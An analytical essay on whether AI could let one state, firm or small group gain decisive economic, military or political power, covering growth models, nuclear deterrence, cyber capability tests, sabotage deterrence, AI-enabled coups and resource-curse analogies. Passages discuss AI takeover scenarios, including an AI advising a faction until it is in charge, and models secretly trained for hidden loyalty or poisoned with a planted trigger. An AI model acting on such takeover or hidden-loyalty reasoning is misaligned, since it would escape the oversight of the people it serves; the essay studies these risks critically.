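where Y0 is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so the larger country grows faster. Suppose one country produces 60 units and grows 3% in the first year, while everyone else together produces 40 and grows 2%.

| Year | Larger country's output | Everyone else's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
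| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Little changes for the first two decades. By year 30 the larger country is growing 30% a year, and its share then rises quickly. The formula gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so it must stop applying before then. Davidson argues only that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country's share to approach 100%.

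The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the other three-quarters trade with one another, they form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. To outgrow such a bloc, a country must start with more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half of world output by itself. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would go from 25% to 73%. The share itself couldn't rise eightfold, because it would exceed 100%. Britain is not a very strong precedent, because it started from a tiny share and never came close to half the world's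 output.

No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade would hurt the leader too. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that if output fell by two-thirds everywhere, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%. It could use that position to bargain for trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. An economy that doubles every year would recover from even a severe loss in a few years.

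This reply assumes that everyone suffers equally. A country that loses the only supplier of a vital machine may lose much more than the supplier does, at least until it can build its own. The supplier also has a reason to help whoever is in second place.

Allies who together outgrew the rest of the world might have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold such a group together, and a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

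Davidson doubts that a lead would keep growing, mainly because technology spreads. A follower can copy in months what took the leader years to discover, and companies in the leading country will want to sell to it. An American company with AI that can design better robots would earn more by working with German factories than by waiting for American ones. German workers would then build the robots by following the AI's instructions, and the next generation would start out in Germany too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing to stay abroad even if the United States has the best AI.

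To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies and citizens. Davidson thinks a bloc of democracies might block sales to authoritarian states, much as existing export controls restrict AI chips, and that a small group that had seized power might block sales to everyone else. Without such restrictions, he expects a lot of diffusion. He is unsure whether an American-led bloc could produce more than 90% of world output.

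Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. By Davidson's figures, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology stops improving, others catch up and its share falls. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it keeps its share for as long as it can defend the claim. It isn't clear that a country with 60% of output could seize more than 60% of space, and rivals who saw this coming would have strong reason to stop it.

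Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI for some months and uses it to acquire $1 trillion worth of robots and factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion in physical capital. If the company's capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches people at most work, the company has only $1.7 trillion over the same period. He later wrote that faster doubling now seemed more plausible to him, because the company's AI would be much more capable than AI that only matches people at most work. The company would also need its government not to intervene as it became an industrial power.

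### Copying at human speed

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks copying may be too slow to matter. He argued in 2019 that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI progress were gradual. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. A company can keep secrets for three years more easily than a country can keep them for 30. Spies, leakers and engineers who take products apart would still be human, so they would not work ten times as fast.

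Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdraws part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in years with one measured in discoveries. Suppose a project has made 300 discoveries that its closest rival hasn't, and the rival makes 100 a year. The project's lead is three years. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 1,000 discoveries a year, and a lead of 300 lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need a lead of 3,000.

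Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research is like a wind that pushes both cars. If it provides most of the acceleration, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. So a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress will struggle to keep its lead. He thinks a project that produced about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a period of rapid progress might still keep enough of its lead.

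In the discussion below the review, he still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, but was no longer sure this would offset the shrinking lead.

A rival with better AI can copy the leader's products faster, so the leader makes less progress in the meantime. Suppose the leader's research runs at 100 times today's pace, and a rival's engineers need a year to take apart and reproduce one of its products. In that year, the leader makes 100 years of progress at today's pace. If the rival has AI that makes the job ten times faster, copying takes about five weeks, and the leader gains ten years. If the rival's AI is as good as the leader's and makes the job 100 times faster, copying takes less than four days, and the leader gains one year.

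Copying should generally be easier to speed up than inventing, because the copier can study a finished product and already knows that the idea works. A rival might use the leader's own AI to do the copying if several companies in the leading country compete to sell it. But the leader's AI could refuse to help reproduce the leader's technology, and a project that relied on AI systems instead of thousands of employees would have fewer people for spies to recruit.

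Physical work gives followers more time. However quickly an AI can design things, a factory still takes months or years to build, a new drug needs trials, and a chip takes weeks to manufacture. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. If AI research sped up a hundredfold while construction only doubled in speed, the leader's designs would be far ahead of what it could build, and a rival with spare factories might have time to obtain some of those designs. The leader's advantage would be much larger in software, where a new design can go straight into use.

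### When better AI speeds up the next model

A technology gap can feed its own growth (a positive λx) only if the AI research feedback loop described earlier exists. But the loop can exist without widening anyone's lead if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI speeds up the search.

Suppose a developer takes 12 months to double its AI's capability for the first time, and a rival starts on the same path six months later. In one case, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before. In the other, AI still helps with research, but the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better, so each doubling takes 25% longer.

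| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability relative to rival's, doublings get quicker | Leader's capability relative to rival's, doublings get slower |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.45 times | 1.39 times |
| 24 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 42 | 5.3 times | 1.24 times |
| 46 | 28 times | 1.23 times |

If a rival always stays six months behind, those six months can eventually become an enormous advantage for the leader, or they can matter less and less. The two cases look almost the same after a year, so an observer who waited for a clearly growing gap would find out late which one was happening.

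The public record up to early 2026 doesn't show a leader pulling away. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that in March 2026, four American developers were within 22 points of one another on a leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers. With a gap that size, users would prefer the first developer's model to the fourth's about 53% of the time. But these preferences may not reflect how useful a model is for research, and the leaderboard leaves out models that developers use only internally.

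AI systems' scores on tests of research skills have risen very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum 15 months later. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Anthropic points out that public tests like these can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

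Claude was by then writing most of the code at Anthropic. Headlines about the same document put its share at 80% (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or above 90% (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Neither figure measures how much faster the company's research was going, because AI may write code that nobody would otherwise have written, and writing code is only one part of developing a model.

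The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. To go further, AI would also have to take over reviewing code, choosing experiments and the other slow parts, and experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

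Anthropic described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because energy and chips run short. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it saw no sign of a slowdown. In the second, AI keeps making people more productive while they decide what to work on, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems develop their successors by themselves. Anthropic placed itself on the second path. It knows far more about its own research than outsiders do, but it also benefits if investors and governments believe its models are improving fast.

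The second path could produce very powerful companies without giving any of them a lead that rivals cannot close. If a model lets 100 people at one developer do the work of 10,000, rivals can do much the same with a model that is a few months older. A lead would become much harder to close if a developer kept such a model for its own research and gave it enough computing power to run the experiments it proposed.

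## Could AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

A country whose AI stayed ahead of everyone else's would still have to turn that lead into military power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in KatjaGrace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

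A decisive military advantage is a very high standard, and what meets it depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. North Korea, for example, can threaten to destroy Seoul but cannot rule it.

AI could give a state a decisive military advantage only if its models were well ahead, its engineers and officers turned them into better weapons or operations, and its armed forces put these into wide use. The state would then have to destroy or block its rivals' nuclear weapons before those rivals could respond.

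### Turning a lead in AI into weapons

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that whether America's fairly short lead over China in AI models matters militarily depends on how fast AI progress becomes military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. The United States could, without anyone noticing, start using AI to analyse the intelligence it already collects, but rivals would see a new fleet of satellites going up long before it was complete.

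In the discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A large state would need a much smaller gain. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, more than a third of the world total. If AI doubled what each of those dollars bought, US military spending would buy more than that of all other countries combined.

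Wealth alone doesn't let a state coerce a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but can do little to make it give way on issues it cares about.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent argument that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He says that disarming a nuclear rival has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and he expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The state leading in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

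Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development took 28% of spending at one and 48% at the other, and administration and sales took a little over a fifth at both. If AI removed 90% of those costs and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of about 1.8 at the first company and 2.6 at the second. A tenfold saving would require production to become about 90% cheaper too. Pimpale expects some savings there, because production also employs engineers and because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

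### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other.

Pimpale thinks satellites could expose submarines. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect, and lasers can find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface if the weather is clear. Underwater drones would then have to follow it, because the satellites would detect it only from time to time.

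Two recent studies by specialists reach the opposite conclusion. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum and space-based sensors, only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) improved detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least the next 20 years.

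Submarines are hard to find partly because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose a navy searches 30 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 3 million squares, for six submarines. If its system wrongly reports a submarine in one square out of 10,000, each search produces about 300 false contacts. If AI cut that error rate to a tenth, about 30 would remain, and the navy would have to check them all while the real submarines kept moving. The other side can create more false contacts by playing recorded submarine noise underwater.

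Stefanick also points out that sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in nearby seas, where the same technology can help them find American submarines sent to hunt those vessels. American missile submarines rely on the size of the open ocean to stay hidden.

*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer sensor network, from the seabed to space, that China plans to extend across several seas. The network could make the western Pacific more dangerous for American attack submarines without exposing missile submarines thousands of kilometres away.

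Winter-Levy cites the Cold War as a reason not to rule out a temporary breakthrough. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Navy could never have destroyed them all at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding the trucks because it can search far more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can.

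The attacker also has to hit the truck before it moves away. A truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started. If each nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover the area. If the truck has driven for 10 minutes, the attacker needs about 11. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. Better tracking and faster missiles together could therefore reduce the number of warheads needed by far more than either would alone.

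The defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving launchers at night or under cloud. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier studies vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assumed the defender would use them badly. But launchers normally stay in their garrisons in peacetime (Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*), so a surprise attack might catch many of them before they moved.

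### The price of a missile shield

An attacker would not need to destroy all of its enemy's weapons if it could shoot down those that survived. The United States is planning a national missile defence called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system meeting President Trump's stated aims would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

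Most of Golden Dome's estimated $1.2 trillion cost would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage just 10 missiles at a time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. An interceptor must already be nearby when a missile launches because it has only three to five minutes to reach the missile while its engine is still burning, but satellites in low orbit spend most of their time over other parts of the world. The interceptors also fall out of orbit after about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 in all. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. Defense One (2026) reports that the head of Golden Dome has conceded that space-based interceptors may be too expensive to build.

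These figures provide a test of Pimpale's argument about cost. The orbiting interceptors would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile they could engage at once. If AI cut the cost per missile engaged tenfold, it would still be over $7 billion. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is expensive at about $350 million each, including silos and control centres. Even after the tenfold cut, a rival that paid as much for its missiles could add 20 for what the defender would spend to stop one more. AI would have to make interceptors about 200 times cheaper, without making missiles cheaper, to equalise the two sides' costs.

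A missile shield is a greater threat to the existing nuclear balance if a first strike has already destroyed most of the other side's missiles. A shield that can stop 10 missiles is nearly useless against 300, but if only four survive the strike, it might stop them all.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

A state could also try to stop its rival's leaders from detecting an attack or ordering a response. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks AI could find weaknesses that let an attacker delay or confuse them. Winter-Levy, too, sees cyber operations as the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. Even a short delay could help an attacker that was also hunting submarines and launchers.

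American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems. Nuclear states use separate networks with different software so that one flaw doesn't disable everything. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Britain's submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

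The attacker also can't rehearse. Testing malicious software on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a copy of the network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it.

### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Each part of a disarming attack could work very well and the whole attack still fail. Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea, 50 mobile launchers and 300 silos. The attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, 98% for each launcher and 99% for each silo. If these chances are independent, it destroys everything with probability

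0.95⁶ × 0.98⁵⁰ × 0.99³⁰⁰,

or about 1.3%. On average about four targets survive. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need to be 99.97% sure of destroying each target.

Real failures would be correlated. A decoy that fools the attacker once may fool it everywhere, so the attacker might destroy all the launchers or miss dozens. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

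Experts disagree about whether an attack that destroyed nearly all of a state's nuclear weapons, but not every one, would be worth anything. Most academic theorists of nuclear deterrence think it wouldn't, because even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons could devastate the United States. American policy has long been to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could strengthen a state's threats well before the state could disarm a rival, provided the rival believed the state could limit the damage from retaliation.

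*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, predicting that a state with a large technological lead could carry out a disarming strike but would not be certain enough of success to risk one. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, add that the technologies used to find nuclear weapons can also help hide them and keep them in contact with national leaders.

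If AI progresses gradually, the evidence favours the sceptics. It is much less informative about a sudden jump, since studies of known sensors can't rule out a method nobody has thought of. Even after such a jump, Winter-Levy expects political doubts and slow military bureaucracies to delay a government. A president told that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would risk losing American cities by attacking if the system was wrong.

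### Cyber operations

Of the military capabilities measured in AI, hacking has probably improved fastest. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute found that models could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

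In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A military attacker would also have to find a way into the right network, stay hidden (perhaps for months), cause the damage at a chosen moment, and exploit it before the victim repaired it.

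Real cyberattacks have often had brief effects. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. An hour before its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Ukrainian forces used other communications and kept fighting.

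AI might let an attacker hack hundreds of targets at once and hack them again as fast as engineers repaired them. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first, so we can't tell which side will gain just from AI getting better at hacking. But power stations and armies that use old equipment may take years to install the fixes.

### What the conquistadors show

People who think a small group with advanced AI could take over the world often compare such a group to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter argued that luck alone seemed an unlikely explanation, because forces of a few hundred men had conquered empires twice. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and that European diseases had killed their opponents.

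Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. The large Indigenous armies therefore don't invalidate the analogy. Spanish experience of war and diplomacy helped Cortés use existing divisions among local peoples.

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* tries to answer the objection about disease by adding the example of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Disease gave the Portuguese no such help in Asia, yet Afonso captured Malacca in 1511 with roughly 1,200 men, although he took ports rather than empires as Cortés and Pizarro had.

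The analogy with the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas is better evidence that a small force can exploit divisions in an unprepared society than that it can defeat a modern nuclear state. Both empires knew almost nothing about Spain and had no way to attack it. Governments today watch their rivals' AI closely, and several could destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons.

### How belief in a prize creates danger

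A state that fears a disarming strike may go to war long before such a strike is possible. Suppose a government rates the harm from a limited war now at 10 and the harm from losing its nuclear deterrent later at 100. If it sees a 5% chance of losing the deterrent, the expected harm from waiting is 5, so it waits. At 20%, the expected harm is 20 and war looks better. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress could be enough to raise the government's estimate from 5% to 20%.

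Less drastic responses are also dangerous. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace-research institute SIPRI, warns that fear of being left behind could lead a state to launch its missiles on warning, before any enemy weapon has landed. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war. A government might also let junior commanders launch without orders or keep its launchers moving faster, either of which would make accidents more likely.

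RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre and Predd, 2025) lists five problems: a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in national power, non-experts who could build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. One example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. But Mitre and Predd think military advantage has more often depended on how widely and how well a state uses a technology than on who had it first. They recommend preparing for all five problems, since solutions to one can make another worse. For instance, racing to get the wonder weapon first could frighten a rival into attacking.

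### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. It argues that a state that sees a rival trying to dominate through AI will disrupt the attempt. The state might begin with spying and covert interference in model training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for sole control. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

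They want states to make it more stable by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals inspect one another's projects.

Critics, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that the threshold for sabotage is unclear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves with every model, and no test score shows that a state is seeking domination. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts early may attack an ordinary commercial project.

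Rivals may also be unable to track each other's AI progress. Satellites can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment but not what its computers are doing. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a real breakthrough or react to one that never happened. Better spying would help, but a company that found a spy might hide its work more carefully.

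Sabotage could also lead to war, because a state that bombed a data centre in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power. Covert sabotage is safer but achieves less. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and probably delayed its programme by a year at most. If two AI rivals each delay the other by six months, the gap between them stays the same.

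Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence has also worked without exact thresholds. This is true, but each side in the Cold War knew roughly how many missiles the other had, and neither had to attack to keep deterrence working. Under MAIM, a state that failed to sabotage its rival in time would lose its protection. Pimpale points out that sabotage can come too late, because the rival may already have trained an AI good enough to give it the advantage.

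### What the United States and China have fielded

The most widely used American system is Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help officers find and choose targets. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on its Maven contract with the software company Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American unit using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This reduction in staff doesn't show that the unit chose better targets.

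In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its roughly three million personnel access to commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil. In January 2026 it told its staff to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of public release. US Central Command confirmed in March that its forces were using AI to sort data in the war with Iran and that people made the final decisions about what to attack.

Physical systems have arrived more slowly. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to field thousands of autonomous drones and vessels by August 2025, but had delivered only hundreds by then.

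China's use of military AI is harder to assess because its armed forces publish less and have not fought a major war since 1979. A SIPRI analysis from February 2026, cited by the US defence department's Irregular Warfare Center, found that China was using AI to manage warships, language models to evaluate threats, and autonomous craft for surveillance and attack. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed large uncrewed submarines and drones designed to fly alongside fighters. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was undergoing arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

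Neither the United States nor China shows clear signs of a growing military lead from AI. The United States has more computing power, better models and recent experience of using AI in war. China has a far larger shipbuilding industry and makes most of the world's small drones, so it may be able to field a good design faster.

China is also making itself harder to disarm. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has already loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos and is developing the ability to launch them on warning of an incoming attack. Even if an American AI system found every Chinese submarine and mobile launcher, the United States would still have to destroy or disable the missiles in those silos before China launched them.

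## How could control of AI become political power?

Nuclear weapons that may protect a country from a rival's AI can't protect its citizens from their own government. Most arguments that AI could upset domestic politics start from how many people a ruler needs. A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. If enough of them refuse, the ruler has to give way. AI that did their work would make refusal less effective.

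Soldiers' refusal worked in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and within three hours 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but his refusal failed because the government replaced him and other commanders obeyed.

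AI could weaken this check long before it replaced everyone. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance that the order succeeds rises to about 59%.

An AI system might also refuse an illegal order. If its developer had trained every copy to do so, putting the system in command would make such an order less likely to succeed. The argument therefore depends on who controls the AI as well as on what it can do.

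| Premise | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rulers need many people to cooperate | Everywhere |
| AI can do those people's work | For some analysis and office work, but little physical work |
| AI obeys its controller where people would refuse | Partly, since developers train models to refuse some requests |
| Few people control the AI | For the best models and chips, less so for open-weight models |

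Governments still need workers' taxes. Individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. But some government work already takes fewer people. The defence contractor Booz Allen says one analyst using Claude Mythos Preview checked eight working computer systems for flaws in 12 days, while similar reviews used to take a larger team months. People who know the systems still have to confirm the flaws and approve the repairs, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

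AI may be able to replace more people in surveillance than in any other work. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, together one for every 60 inhabitants. Software can now transcribe calls and recognise faces with a tiny fraction of that staff. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is some of the best evidence that AI already helps rulers stay in power, although the governments still needed police to make arrests.

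### A coup with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors for a sudden seizure of power. It focuses mainly on future AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

One risk factor is AI that is loyal to a leader. A president could have the military acquire robots that put presidential commands above the law, and would then need to persuade fewer soldiers to follow illegal orders. Another is that an executive or engineer at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the armed forces might install it without knowing. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.

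The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people in charge of an AI project could keep its best system to themselves and use it for planning and hacking that would otherwise take thousands of accomplices. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in established democracies.

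Someone plotting a coup might not need many armed robots. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to join whichever side they expect to win. A small group can therefore succeed if it captures the broadcasting station and appears certain to win, much as a firm can come to dominate a market because buyers expect it to. A few hundred armed robots that reliably followed orders could also make a coup appear certain to succeed.

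Experiments support part of the concern about hidden loyalties. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, even one trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest model tested. But their trigger only made the models produce gibberish. It would be much harder to make a model secretly work for one person through months of varied tasks without its testers noticing.

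No army could stage a coup with AI alone in 2026, because most weapons still need crews. Exclusive access to powerful AI is a more immediate risk because it doesn't require robots. Unwire.hk reports that Anthropic already limits Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud to American public-sector security teams that pass its checks. Such limits keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but they also mean fewer people can use it.

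### Living off AI like an oil state

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe an economic route from control of AI to political power that doesn't require anyone to plot a takeover. They argue that governments and companies invest in people both because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax a few AI companies and their business customers instead, and would gain much less from educating people.

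Drago and Laine compare this future with states that depend on oil revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They suggest watching for rich countries' revenue to start looking like an oil state's. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need soldiers and officials.

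Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. He suggested that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in response that many oil states might have been autocracies even without oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic.

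Jørgen Andersen and Ross offered a way to reconcile these results in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil began to hold back democracy only around 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. If this is right, the political effect of AI will depend on who collects the profits as well as how large they are.

Strong institutions also seem to help. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or more than $300,000 per person.

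Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that Oman's government spent money on welfare to win people over because Marxist rebels threatened the sultan's rule in the 1960s and 1970s. A ruler whose AI could detect and crush any rebellion would have less reason to win people over.

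The analogy also assumes that AI will be as profitable to its owners as oil. Suppose AI does work worth $1 trillion a year and costs $200 billion to run. A monopoly could keep nearly $800 billion. If several suppliers compete, the price falls towards $200 billion and customers keep most of the difference. The government then has many companies and people to tax, though workers replaced by AI would still lose their wages and the power to strike.

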